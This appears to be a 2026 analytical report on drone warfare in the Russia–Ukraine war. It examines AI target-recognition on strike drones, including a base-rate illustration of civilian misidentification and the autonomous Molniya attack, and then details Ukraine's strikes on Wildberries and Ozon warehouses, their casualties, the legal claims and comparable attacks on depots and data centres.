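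These accounts can all be true. The ministry was advertising what the equipment can do, the Azov officer was explaining what his corps allows, and Farrell watched one regiment with one type of drone. The satellite link makes human control practical at these distances, and Farrell notes that even the Hornet, which costs about $5,000, carries a Starlink terminal. But a terminal does not prove that a person approves each attack, and Kuzyakin claims that the Ukrainians use it to watch the drones at work.

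According to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), AI guidance removes the need for a link altogether. That is true of the last part of an attack, once the software has locked on, and of a whole search if commanders allow it. But the Azov officer and Farrell describe most of the flying differently.

### Losses on the roads

RSIS reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles across southern and eastern Ukraine in May 2026, the peak of a rise that began in January. The Ukrainian magazine Tyzhden counted more than a thousand confirmed middle strikes over the year to June in *Як українські дрони душать логістику Росії* (2026) ("How Ukrainian drones are choking Russia's logistics"). Its total includes strikes on bridges, depots, railways and air defences as well as vehicles.

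Ukrainian claims are higher. Korshak's *EXPLAINED* (2026) reports that by mid-June the drones had destroyed hundreds of fuel trucks and cut traffic by 71%, and attributes the traffic figure to Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports the Defence Ministry's claim that its forces had quadrupled their destruction of equipment and supply routes at this depth within a few months. That increase is hard to interpret without the starting figure.

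*Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (Mukhina, 2026) gives the largest figure. At May's rate of 130 assessed strikes a month, destroying 100,000 vehicles would take 64 years. The figure must therefore cover much more than middle strikes, and it probably includes vehicles hit in the far more numerous short-range drone attacks near the front.

Civilian casualties on these roads are much less clear. On 21 June, Sergei Aksyonov, the Russian-installed governor of Crimea, said that a Ukrainian drone attack there had killed four people and wounded 28, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine attack kills five as Crimea halts public fuel sales* (2026). The fifth death in the headline was on a ferry in Russia's Krasnodar region. Aksyonov's figures cover one attack across all of Crimea, so they are not a toll for the highways, and they do not show whether software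 chose any of the targets.

Russian state media have made a broader accusation. Фещук (2026) writes in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* ("Expert explains how American Hornet drones are guided") that Hornets use AI to target civilian sites and buses. The expert is again Kuzyakin, but his quoted words make a weaker claim. He warns that a bus, even one carrying children, could be attacked because nobody knows what a machine-vision system will do. He does not identify any bus that a Hornet has hit. The risk he describes is still real, and simple arithmetic shows how large it could be.

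### Why a small error rate can mean many civilian vehicles

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 50 of them are military. The recognition software finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of the civilian ones as military. It therefore marks 45 military vehicles (90% of 50) and about 48 civilian ones (5% of 950). These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any real drone.

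Slightly more than half of the marked vehicles are civilian, although the software has classified about 95% of the traffic correctly. It has marked nearly all of the military vehicles, but civilian vehicles are so numerous that the small share marked by mistake is larger in number. A drone that attacked the first vehicle it marked would be about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one.

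With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, the software would mark about 10 civilian vehicles, and 83% of all marked vehicles would be military. If *s* is the military share of the traffic, *h* the share of military vehicles that the software finds and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of marked vehicles that are military is *hs* / (*hs* + *f*(1 − *s*)). In the table, *h* stays at 90% while *s* and *f* vary.

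| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Marked at a 5% false-alarm rate | Marked at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 military, about 50 civilian (15% military) | 9 military, about 10 civilian (48% military) |
| 50 | 45 military, about 48 civilian (49% military) | 45 military, about 10 civilian (83% military) |
| 200 | 180 military, 40 civilian (82% military) | 180 military, 8 civilian (96% military) |

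The same software could therefore be fairly reliable on a military supply track but dangerous on a road used by holidaymakers. Testing the software on a range full of army vehicles would be a poor guide to how it performs in ordinary traffic.

The campaign can change the military share of traffic. If traffic fell by 71%, as Ukraine claims, and every vehicle that stayed away was civilian, 290 of the original 1,000 would remain and 50 of them would still be military. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the military share of the marked vehicles would rise from 49% to 79%. If army drivers switched to other roads instead, the share would fall.

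A human check can remove many of the errors. Suppose an operator checked all 93 marked vehicles, rejected nine in ten of the civilian ones and approved all the military ones. About five civilian vehicles would remain alongside the 45 military ones. A real operator might do worse, because he sees the same blurred picture as the software and may have only seconds to judge it. The Azov Corps's policy of leaving the decision to operators could still make a large difference to who gets hit.

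The calculation also assumes that each vehicle is plainly military or civilian, but fuel tankers often aren't. Aksyonov suspended fuel sales to the public across Crimea in June, so drivers there and the Russian army were competing for the same scarce fuel. A camera image can show that a vehicle is a tanker but not who will use its fuel. The Azov officer's units rely on intelligence to know which cargoes to look for.

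### Decoys and disguise

Both armies use decoys, such as inflatable tanks, to draw fire away from real equipment. Ukraine's ministry claims that its software can ignore them by comparing an object's shape, surface texture and engine heat with those of real equipment. A rubber tank with no engine should look wrong to a thermal camera, but heat does not help to distinguish an army truck from a commercial one, because both have warm engines.

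Disguise makes a real target look like something else. Photographs that appeared in June 2026 show Russian military trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint, even on the wheels. The patterns are apparently meant to confuse software trained on trucks in standard colours. They may work for a while, but the Ukrainians can add pictures of striped trucks to the training data. The paint could even help the attacker wherever a person checks the image, because civilian hauliers don't paint their trucks this way.

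CSIS describes decoys and camouflage as a problem for recognition software, but also says the software can handle them better than the human eye. Both claims are plausible, because the software's performance depends on how recently its developers retrained it and what the enemy has changed since. Russia is working on the same problem, and the company Kronshtadt offers a system, Mushtra-E, that lets a unit retrain its recognition software on images from its own drones.

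The disguise most dangerous to civilians is probably an army's use of commercial trucks to move its supplies. Software that looks only for army trucks will miss these vehicles. If an attacker responds by adding commercial trucks to the target list, recognition software loses most of its potential to protect civilian drivers.

### What has changed since 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. CSIS had similarly found that year that there were no truly autonomous systems on the battlefield in Ukraine and that humans still made the decisions to attack. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

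There were already exceptions. A Ukrainian radio-warfare expert had seen Russia fly groups of up to six drones with differently coloured wings, which apparently let the drones recognise one another. The drones carried cameras and computers and reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine had announced a "mothership" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets for them. The Institute for the Study of War regarded both as trials.

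CSIS goes further in its later study of Russia, judging that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. This drone, the V2U, matches the earlier description in its wing markings and behaviour. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment for an operator to control the drone. CSIS is more sceptical about other Russian claims. It found no evidence that Kronshtadt had fielded the coordinated swarms it had promoted since 2021, and Ukrainian specialists doubted that a Lancet had guided itself in a much-publicised attack on a sea drone.

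The best-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Molniya is a cheap foam-and-plywood drone that Russian volunteers first built in garages. Meduza reports evidence that this version chose its own final target. It had a camera but no antenna to link it to an operator, and the group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals. Its Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, contained terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target it should recognise. Investigators could read the code because nobody had encrypted it, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports.

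The computer, the missing antenna and the recognition code together make a strong case, though neither of the first two proves much alone. Ukraine's Vector reconnaissance drones carry the same model of computer, and their maker keeps people in charge of decisions. A drone flying to coordinates does not need an antenna. The main weakness of the case is that nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials. The New York Times reporters saw the computers inside two other wrecked drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

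An operator is thought to have made the main targeting decision by programming the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software then had to find propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks. The deaths therefore seem to have resulted from a human decision to attack a petrol station and the drone's failure to avoid an obstacle, and there is no sign that the software mistook a person for a propane tank.

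Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) similarly limits its claim to deaths that Russia inflicted, so it does not conflict with reports of Ukraine's test at Chasiv Yar. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

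The clearest change since 2025 is that recognition software is used more in practice. Ukrainian units now send cheap drones equipped with it along supply roads every day. The units say a person approves the target in most cases. Both sides have also tried removing human approval. Nobody has published how many attacks software has completed without that approval, so the share of strikes that are autonomous by the Red Cross's definition is unknown.

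### Does recognition software pick out warehouses?

No public evidence shows that Ukraine has used target-recognition software against the Wildberries or Ozon warehouses. The ministry mentions depots among the targets of its middle-strike drones, and the software can reportedly lock onto a designated structure as well as a vehicle, but the warehouses around Moscow are far beyond those drones' range. Fire Point's disclosures about the FP-1 cover matching images with maps and making final corrections, which would get the drone to a known point without identifying the building.

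*Ukraine's Punishing Mid-Range Drone Bombardment of Russia* (Korshak, 2026) lists the FP-1 and the Liutyi among the drones that Ukraine sends against rail hubs and fuel depots deeper in the occupied territories. Their use in that campaign does not show that either drone carries the Hornet's recognition software, or that crews switch such software on when they send either one to Moscow.

An attacker has little reason to use such software against a large warehouse, because coordinates are enough to hit it and a fire can start almost anywhere inside. Recognition is more useful against a fixed target when the attacker wants to hit something small. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases, drones launched from trucks used computer vision against parked bombers, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the software searched for the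 tanks within the site. An attacker might also use software to find a particular part of a warehouse, or to confirm that the drone had reached the right building after a long flight without satellite signals.

Russia may be moving its own long-range drones in that direction. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov claims that a new Shahed, the MS001, carries the same Nvidia computer and a thermal camera, and can select the most valuable target it finds instead of only following coordinates. He calls it a "digital predator", according to Tom's Hardware. If he is right, a Shahed sent to an industrial district could pick out a building or vehicle there by itself. The presence of a computer and a camera is not enough to support his claim, which would need readable code of the kind that investigators found in the Molniya.

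Similar proof about Ukraine's drones may be harder to get. Russia has shot down many of them and can examine the wreckage, but CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian developers encrypt the onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. Russia's silence about recognition software in the warehouse strikes is therefore only weak evidence that the drones did not carry it.

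## What happened to the Wildberries and Ozon warehouses?

Ukraine's campaign against Russia's online retailers began on the night of 17–18 July 2026, and drones were still hitting their warehouses in November. Most of the details come from the retailers, Russian regional governors and Ukraine's Defence Ministry. All of them have an interest in how the strikes are reported, but photographs and satellite images confirm some of the biggest fires.

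### The first two weeks

On the first night, drones hit Wildberries warehouses in Elektrostal, just east of Moscow, and in Kotovsk, in the Tambov region to the south-east. Davit Khachatryan, a researcher in international law, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) that the strikes killed eight warehouse workers and injured more than 70 people. Nearly all the deaths occurred at Kotovsk, which reopened after five days. The fire at Elektrostal, a distribution hub for Moscow, burned for three days.

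Early on 22 July, drones set fire to warehouses in the Krasnodar and Stavropol regions of southern Russia. Two days later Tatyana Kim, the founder and head of Wildberries, reported strikes in St Petersburg, in the surrounding Leningrad region and on a warehouse in Simferopol, in Crimea, which is occupied Ukrainian territory. Litvinova (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ukraine hits Russia's largest online marketplace, hurting small businesses*, that drones had by then hit seven sites in a week.

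A week later she put the total at 16. On 30 July a depot burned in the Penza region, where the governor said that four people were injured and 200 workers were evacuated. The same day a drone attacked a warehouse in Sarapul, in the Udmurtia region, and Wildberries said that everyone had got out safely. On 31 July the company confirmed a hit in Volgograd, and the Russian news outlet Astra reported a fire at a depot in Zelenodolsk, near Kazan. The number of sites hit is a poor guide to how much burned, because the damage varied a great deal. After an attack in Ryazan, for example, Wildberries said that it had saved most of the goods (Litvinova, 2026, *Ukraine hits more outlets of Russia's largest online marketplace*).

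### Yekaterinburg and Koledino

In August the drones flew further and hit larger buildings. On 7 August a Liutyi drone struck a 158,000-square-metre hub in Yekaterinburg, in the Urals. Khachatryan puts the distance from the border at roughly 1,700 kilometres, while the Associated Press gave more than 2,000. The lower figure is closer to the straight-line distance, but a drone that detours around air defences has to fly further.

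Kim claimed that Ukraine sent more than 200 drones at the Yekaterinburg hub in a single attack, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Wildberries CEO speaks out after week of Ukrainian warehouse strikes*. She seems to have said this around 31 July, a week before the hit that Khachatryan lists, so drones may have attacked the hub more than once.

The raid of 16 August set fire to Wildberries' Koledino warehouse south of Moscow, which Ukraine says is the company's largest. Fires also broke out at the Severnoye Domodedovo logistics park. The Kyiv Independent's *Putin breaks silence on Ukraine Wildberries attacks* reports that on the same day Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed to have put seven of Wildberries' ten largest logistics centres out of action.

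By late August Khachatryan had counted more than twenty Wildberries warehouses hit since the campaign began. The ministry gave a figure of 15 on 23 August, which covered only the largest hubs. The sites that Khachatryan and Litvinova name are in 17 regions, counting Crimea and the city of St Petersburg as one each.

### The attacks on Ozon

On 22 August Ukraine began striking a second company, Ozon, the main rival of Wildberries. The strike on Ozon's logistics centre in Chapaevsk, in the Samara region, injured several people and started a fire that burned for two days. Ozon closed the centre indefinitely. Meduza's *Ukraine is now striking warehouses belonging to another Russian online marketplace* (2026) compiled the company's statements on each attack from that day to 27 August.

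A warehouse in the Orenburg region caught fire on 23 August, but no one was hurt. The next night drones hit Ozon centres in Makhachkala, in Dagestan, and in Enem, a village outside Krasnodar. Several people were hurt in Makhachkala, where videos show drones flying into the building and exploding in fireballs. A satellite image shows the Enem warehouse on fire. On 27 August a centre in Ufa, in the Urals, suffered what Ozon called minor damage.

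Ozon's statements describe damage at five sites in six days. News reports give higher counts because they include warehouses that drones threatened but did not damage. The Moscow Times' *At Least 3 Killed as Ukrainian Drones Target Ozon Hubs* (2026) reports that drones targeted four Ozon centres on 24 August. Ozon said drones damaged two of them and that it evacuated the other two, in Adygeysk and Nevinnomyssk, as a precaution. It also evacuated a warehouse in Orenburg on 27 August. Farrell's *Russian e-commerce giant Ozon reports Ukrainian attacks on facilities in Ufa, Orenburg* (2026) lists that warehouse as attacked.

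On the night of 4 November, another drone set fire to an Ozon centre in Adygea, the republic next to Krasnodar that includes Enem and Adygeysk. Ozon evacuated the staff and initially reported no injuries, according to *Drone strikes warehouse in southern Russia, online retailer Ozon claims* (Ivanyshyn, 2026). The company withdrew the stock in the damaged building from sale and said it would cancel orders it could no longer fill. It did not say which of its Adygea sites had burned, and the newspaper could not verify the details.

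### Who died, and where

Russian officials supplied most of the casualty figures. The Russian state news agency Sputnik gives the governors' counts for the first night, including seven deaths at Kotovsk, in *联合国：乌军袭击俄电商巨头Wildberries仓库可能构成战争罪* (2026) ("UN: Ukrainian attacks on warehouses of Russian e-commerce giant Wildberries may constitute a war crime"). If the total was eight, one person died at Elektrostal. For 22 July, the German broadcaster DW reports one death in the Krasnodar region, but the governor did not say whether it was at the Wildberries warehouse.

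| Date | Place | Deaths | What the reports say about the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Kotovsk | 7 | Wildberries warehouse |
| 18 July | Elektrostal | 1 | Wildberries warehouse, inferred from the total of eight workers |
| 22 July | Krasnodar region | 1 | Not specified |
| 4 August | Moscow region | 5 | Khachatryan includes them in the campaign but names no building |
| About 11 August | Voronezh | 1 | Khachatryan includes it in the campaign but names no building |
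| 16 August | Moscow region | 1 | Somewhere in the region, during the raid that hit Koledino |
| 24 August | Krasnodar region | 3 | A children's centre |

Khachatryan's figures add up to 15 deaths by 16 August, which is a reasonable estimate of the toll. But only the eight people who died on the first night were clearly warehouse workers, and some of the others may have died elsewhere during the same raids.

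The Associated Press reported nine deaths by late July, one more than Khachatryan did. The ninth could be the death in the Krasnodar region, or someone who died away from the warehouses on the first weekend, because the agency had reported nine dead at "warehouses and other sites" in an earlier headline.

Counts of the injured differ more. The governors' figures in Sputnik add up to 49, with 25 people injured at Kotovsk and 24 at Elektrostal. Khachatryan gives more than 70. UN Geneva (2026), the UN's summary of a press briefing on 21 July, gives the Russian authorities' figure of 86. Officials may have found more injured people later. The UN figure may also be higher because it covers attacks "including" those on the two warehouses, so some of the 86 could have been hurt elsewhere.

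The three people who died on 24 August were teenagers. Local officials said that drone debris had fallen on a "private children's center" in Krasnodar, The Moscow Times reports. Maria Lvova-Belova, the Kremlin's commissioner for children's rights, said that six more children were in hospital. The newspaper's headline mentions the deaths and the Ozon hubs together, so readers could wrongly conclude that the teenagers died at one of the hubs.

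The deaths may still be connected to the warehouse campaign. The Ozon centre at Enem, just outside Krasnodar, burned the same night, so the drone could have been heading there. The mention of debris suggests that air defences had already hit the drone. But Ukraine also attacks oil refineries in the region, and the officials did not say where the drone was going.

Most of the confirmed warehouse deaths happened at the first two sites. The next 14 sites, up to 31 July, added at most one death to the Associated Press total. Evacuation probably explains part of the difference, since managers elsewhere knew by then a warehouse could be a target. At the Penza depot, 200 workers were evacuated, and Ozon later cleared buildings whenever drones approached. The Ozon statements that Meduza compiled mention injuries but no deaths.

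### How much floor space did the strikes destroy?

Kim has said that Wildberries had more than 200 logistics facilities in 2025, with a total floor area of over 5.2 million square metres, or an average of about 26,000 square metres each. Koledino, at 250,000 square metres, was almost ten times the average.

Wildberries lost roughly 10% of its storage in the first seven or so strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in *Russia weighs state support for Wildberries after drone strikes* (Vimal, 2026). Seven buildings are at most 3.5% of the company's more than 200 buildings, so Ukraine was evidently choosing large ones. Sergei Semko of Data Insight, a Moscow online-retail research company, estimated that the sites hit in the Moscow, Tambov, Krasnodar and Stavropol regions accounted for about 12% of total storage, but warned that there was not enough data for a proper assessment.

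Khachatryan cites a DW estimate that 1.2 to 1.5 million square metres, or 17 to 22% of capacity, had been lost by 5 August. Those percentages imply a total of about 7 million square metres, well above Kim's figure for 2025. The company had planned to expand in 2026, so the larger total may simply be more recent. With Kim's total, the same losses would be 23 to 29% of capacity.

That estimate excludes Yekaterinburg and Koledino, which drones hit later. If both buildings were total losses, the sum would rise to between 1.6 and 1.9 million square metres, or 23 to 27% of 7 million. That probably overstates the lasting damage, because a fire may spare part of a building, and Kotovsk was working again within a week of a strike that killed seven people. The same caution applies to the Defence Ministry's claim about the ten largest centres, since a site can be out of action for five days or permanently.

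### How Ukraine explained the strikes

Zelensky gave the first explanation immediately after the strikes of 18 July, saying that the facilities supplied "sanctioned components for the production of drones and navigation equipment", according to Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?*. He later added that they had supplied other equipment to the Russian military. He did not name Wildberries, but he made a claim about what particular buildings were used for, which someone with access to the records could in principle check.

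By late July he was defending the campaign on broader grounds, arguing that Wildberries made it possible to sell and distribute tactical goods. Ukrainian officials pointed to bulletproof vests and fibre-optic cable on the platform. Some short-range drones unwind such cable behind them as they fly, giving the pilot a link that cannot be jammed. Because this argument is based on what Wildberries sells, it applies equally to every warehouse the company owns, including those that never held such goods.

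Zelensky also described the strikes as part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions". The European Union had imposed conventional sanctions on the Wildberries bank that July for contributing to the Russian state budget, and Poland had sanctioned the company itself in 2022. Ukrainian analysts close to the effort likewise said that, besides their military purpose, the strikes were meant to damage the economy and so reduce the budget that pays for the war.

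Other officials talked about public opinion. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the operations were meant to disrupt the "illusion of a comfortable peacetime". Karas, whose regiment took part in the Koledino strike, had expressed a similar hope. A senior Ukrainian official gave the Financial Times another reason, saying the first strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on the parcel company Nova Poshta. That explanation weakens Ukraine's legal case, given the ban on reprisals against civilian objects.

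Five weeks into the campaign, the Defence Ministry was still giving a military reason for the strikes alongside an economic one. When it confirmed the first Ozon strike, it said that hitting "storage centers for dual-use goods" was making it harder for the enemy to operate and was also hurting the Russian economy, Farrell reports. But the military reason had become less specific, since "dual-use goods" could describe much of what an electronics shop sells, and the ministry did not say what the Chapaevsk warehouse had contained.

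Khachatryan argues that Ukraine had come to treat the whole company as the target. He cites a cyber operation on 10 and 11 August that Ukraine's military intelligence service said had disrupted Wildberries' customer service and payment systems, which have nothing to do with storing drone components. He also points to the number of sites, the speed of the campaign and the language of sanctions.

This is good evidence that Ukraine wanted to harm the company, but weaker evidence of how planners chose each building. Governments often have several reasons for an attack and may announce the ones that sound best to the public. Ukrainian planners could have had a separate intelligence file on every warehouse while Zelensky talked about sanctions, but Ukraine has not published any such files.

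### How the companies and the Kremlin replied

Kim called the attackers terrorists in an address to sellers that Meduza (2026) published. She said they were hiding their true motives behind the accusation that Wildberries sold military goods, and that Amazon and Alibaba sold the same things. She also said that Wildberries was repelling most of the attacks, and that it had dozens of offers of warehouse space to lease in Russia and abroad and had already signed some contracts.

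She went further and claimed that Ukraine had publicly admitted targeting ordinary citizens. Karas and Brovdi didn't quite say that. They spoke of making Russians feel the war, which is not the same as trying to kill them, though people working the night shift at Kotovsk may not have seen the difference.

In the statements that Meduza compiled, Ozon mostly gave practical information, such as which centres had closed and whether anyone was hurt. Both companies had a reason to play down the damage because they needed to reassure customers and sellers. Earlier in July, Wildberries had changed its terms so that it was not liable for goods lost in drone attacks, but it began paying support to affected sellers within a week of the first strikes.

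On 21 July the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, rejected Ukraine's account, saying "it is not the case" that the warehouses supplied the army, and accused Ukraine of striking civilian targets. By then Russia's Investigative Committee had opened a criminal case under the article on terrorism rather than the one on prohibited methods of warfare, a choice Meduza finds odd. Vladimir Putin did not comment publicly until 19 August, a month after the first strikes. He told a government council that such attacks had no critical consequences and never could have, but he also pressed for repairs.

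### What was in the warehouses?

Wildberries is a marketplace, so much of the stock in its warehouses belongs to other businesses. Semko estimates that 500,000 to 800,000 sellers use the platform, which stores and delivers their goods, and that it handles 52% of all online orders in Russia. Given that share, soldiers very likely buy some things there. But military goods very likely make up only a small part of the stock, because the warehouses also hold clothes, toys, books and cosmetics for the whole country.

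The platform sells things that soldiers use. Associated Press journalists who searched the website in July found body armour, helmets, radios and other electronics. Sellers had marked some items as "tested in the SVO" or "SVO fighters' choice", using the Russian initials for "special military operation", the Kremlin's term for the war. Meduza also confirms that military gear and drone parts are on sale.

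Kim's comparison with Amazon and Alibaba only partly answers this. She is right that body armour and radios are ordinary products on large marketplaces, but her comparison does not cover labels that advertise a product's use in this war. Those labels suggest that sellers expected soldiers, or people buying for them, to be among their customers. But the labels are only advertising, and a hiker might buy a jacket marked as a soldier's choice for the same reason people elsewhere buy "military-grade" torches.

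The number of such sales is much harder to establish. Neither the Associated Press nor Meduza says how many military items the platform sold or what share went to soldiers. A website search shows which items are for sale on one day, but not how many of each are sold.

It also matters who places the orders. A defence ministry can buy in bulk under contract and have the goods delivered to its depots, while soldiers, relatives and volunteers can buy single radios or vests as ordinary customers. The advertising labels fit individual purchases better, since a ministry would probably already know which vests were popular with its troops. Meduza's journalists had not heard of the Defence Ministry using Wildberries to ship weapons, and Khachatryan writes that Ukraine has never alleged state purchases through the warehouses.

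That is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's statement that the warehouses were supplying the Russian military, unless he was counting soldiers' private orders as supply. If he meant army contracts, Ukraine has published no evidence of them.

Evidence about individual buildings is weaker still. A website listing does not show which warehouse holds the item, and Wildberries moves stock between sites. After the first strikes, it offered sellers free transfers. Showing that the Kotovsk warehouse was supplying the army in July would require stock records, delivery addresses, an intercepted order or a witness from inside. Zelensky's statements about the buildings included no such proof, and neither the Associated Press nor Meduza found any.

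There is even less evidence about Ozon. The Associated Press searched only the Wildberries site, and the Defence Ministry gave only its general phrase about dual-use goods when it announced the first Ozon strike.

Ukraine may have better secret evidence, and publishing it could expose an informant or an intercepted channel. Russia could answer the charge by releasing the warehouses' delivery records, but those would also reveal any orders that soldiers had placed. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Meduza thought the warehouses were unlikely to qualify as military objectives, but said a firmer answer would need far more information than civilians can now obtain.

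### What the UN human rights office said

On 21 July Thameen Al-Kheetan, a spokesman for the UN human rights office, briefed reporters in Geneva on the war. The Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, then ran *В ООН назвали удары ВСУ по складам Wildberries военным преступлением* (2026) ("UN calls Ukrainian strikes on Wildberries warehouses a war crime"), but the article's summary says only that the strikes may be a war crime. The state news agency RIA Novosti made a similar claim, which the Lithuanian news site 15min examined in *Ar tikrai JTO pripažino, kad smūgiai Rusijos sandėliams* ("Did the UN really find that strikes on Russian warehouses are a war crime?").

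Al-Kheetan's words were more general. He said that recent attacks had caused civilian casualties across Ukraine and in Russia, and that IHL strictly protects civilians and civilian infrastructure. He then added that "any such deliberate attack is a war crime", as quoted in UN Geneva's *UN Human Rights spokesperson Thameen Al Kheetan and Danielle Bell* (2026). He was stating a rule that covers both countries. The UN's summary of the briefing mentions Wildberries only later, when relaying the Russian authorities' casualty figures, and contains no finding that the warehouse strikes were a crime.

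According to Sputnik's headline, the UN said that the strikes may constitute a war crime. That goes well beyond what Al-Kheetan said. Further down the same article, he says that his office could not independently verify the information or confirm that the attacks were deliberate.

*UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries* reports that Al-Kheetan also called for investigations into all attacks that had harmed civilians, "both in Ukraine and in Russia". Ukraine has since publicly confirmed that it meant to hit the warehouses, so an investigator's harder task would be to find out whether the buildings were civilian and what the Ukrainian planners knew about them.

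At the same briefing, Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine, said the mission had recorded 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured in Russia in the first half of 2026, a rise of 121% on the year before. Those figures came from open sources, and the mission had not verified them. In Ukraine, where it has access, it documented 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured over the same six months, more than five times as many deaths. All these casualties preceded the first strike on a Wildberries warehouse.

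## How have parcel depots and data centres elsewhere been attacked?

Russia had damaged or destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian parcel depots before Ukraine attacked Wildberries, and Iran had struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf more than four months before that attack. In late September 2026 Russia began attacking data centres in Kyiv. Ukraine responded in October by hitting data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company.

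### Parcel depots and warehouses in Ukraine

A Ukrainian official gave the parcel company Nova Poshta's losses as a reason for the first Wildberries strikes. Meduza reports that, by the company's count at the start of 2026, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed more than 400 of its branches and terminals. That total includes both local branches, where customers collect parcels, and large sorting terminals. It may also include buildings that Russia damaged while aiming at something else.

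Some of the attacks in the summer of 2026 are hard to explain as accidents. On 15 June three ballistic missiles struck Nova Poshta's largest sorting centre, in Kyiv, which strongly suggests that Russia meant to hit it. On 19 July, the day after the first strikes on Wildberries, Russia destroyed a Nova Poshta terminal in Kharkiv. Nova Poshta presumably delivers to soldiers, as Wildberries does, but that would not show that either building was supplying the army.

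Russia gave a more specific reason for a strike on the morning of 15 November that year, which damaged a company's warehouse buildings in the Vyshhorod district, north of Kyiv, and started a fire. The regional administration had no information about casualties, according to NV's *Russian forces attack Kyiv Oblast, damaging warehouses* (2026). Ukraine's air force had reported a jet-powered drone heading for Vyshhorod that morning. Russia had launched 132 drones, including decoys, since the previous evening, and Ukraine claimed to have shot down or suppressed 106.

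The next day Russia's Defence Ministry announced that its forces had struck a warehouse in the Kyiv region where the Ukrainian army stored drones and components, according to Sputnik's *Russian Strikes Hammer Ukraine’s Military Supply Lines* (2026). The ministry didn't name the company or the town and offered no evidence. The date and area fit the Vyshhorod fire, but Russia may have meant another building. Ukraine would be unlikely to confirm the claim if the warehouse had held drones, so its silence doesn't show whether it did.

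### Railways and petrol stations

Russia has also attacked the railways, which carry passengers and civilian freight as well as army supplies. In autumn 2025 locomotive depots were the main targets of its attacks on Konotop, Odesa and Poltava, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. The authorities in Konotop expected to rebuild their depot only after the war. Attacking a depot is an efficient way to stop trains, because wagons can't move without locomotives, but the locomotives lost there would have pulled passenger trains too.

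These attacks continued after July 2026. In its November statement, the Defence Ministry also claimed to have hit fuel stores at the port of Mykolaiv and a locomotive that hauled goods for the Ukrainian army. Later that month, Russian drones hit railways and power supplies again, killing people, according to Euronews' *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026).

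Russia also attacked petrol stations before the summer. OSW reports that it damaged five in Kharkiv on 1 May and six more the next day. Attacks on petrol stations and other logistics sites in Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia around the same time killed two people and injured 37. The Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July followed these attacks, which supports the view that people had chosen that kind of target and left only the last step to the drone's software.

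### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

A data centre is a building full of networked computers. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out such computers to other companies and governments, so one building can run services for thousands of unrelated customers.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at targets across the Gulf. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. In a statement quoted by The Intercept, Amazon described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

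It is less clear whether Iran was aiming at a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain. Just Security cites reports that a drone hit nearby and damaged the building indirectly. The drone may have narrowly missed the data centre, or Iran may have been aiming at something else. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts all three sites as targets. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, reports that Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again later in March and in April. The repeated damage makes it more likely that Iran was aiming at them by then, but it does not show whether Iran was aiming at the data centre the first time.

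Accounts of the timing differ too. The Intercept places the strikes three days after the war began. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) dates the reports of the attacks to 3 March and mentions earlier reports that debris from a strike had shut down an Amazon centre. The later dates may reflect when the news came out.

The failures quickly cut people in the Emirates off from banking and food-delivery apps that ran on Amazon's computers, and the company urged its customers to copy their data to other regions. Service in the Emirates was still disrupted on 11 March, ten days after the strikes. According to SMEX, Amazon expected full restoration to take months. A customer with an up-to-date copy of its data elsewhere could probably recover much sooner, without waiting for Amazon to repair the building.

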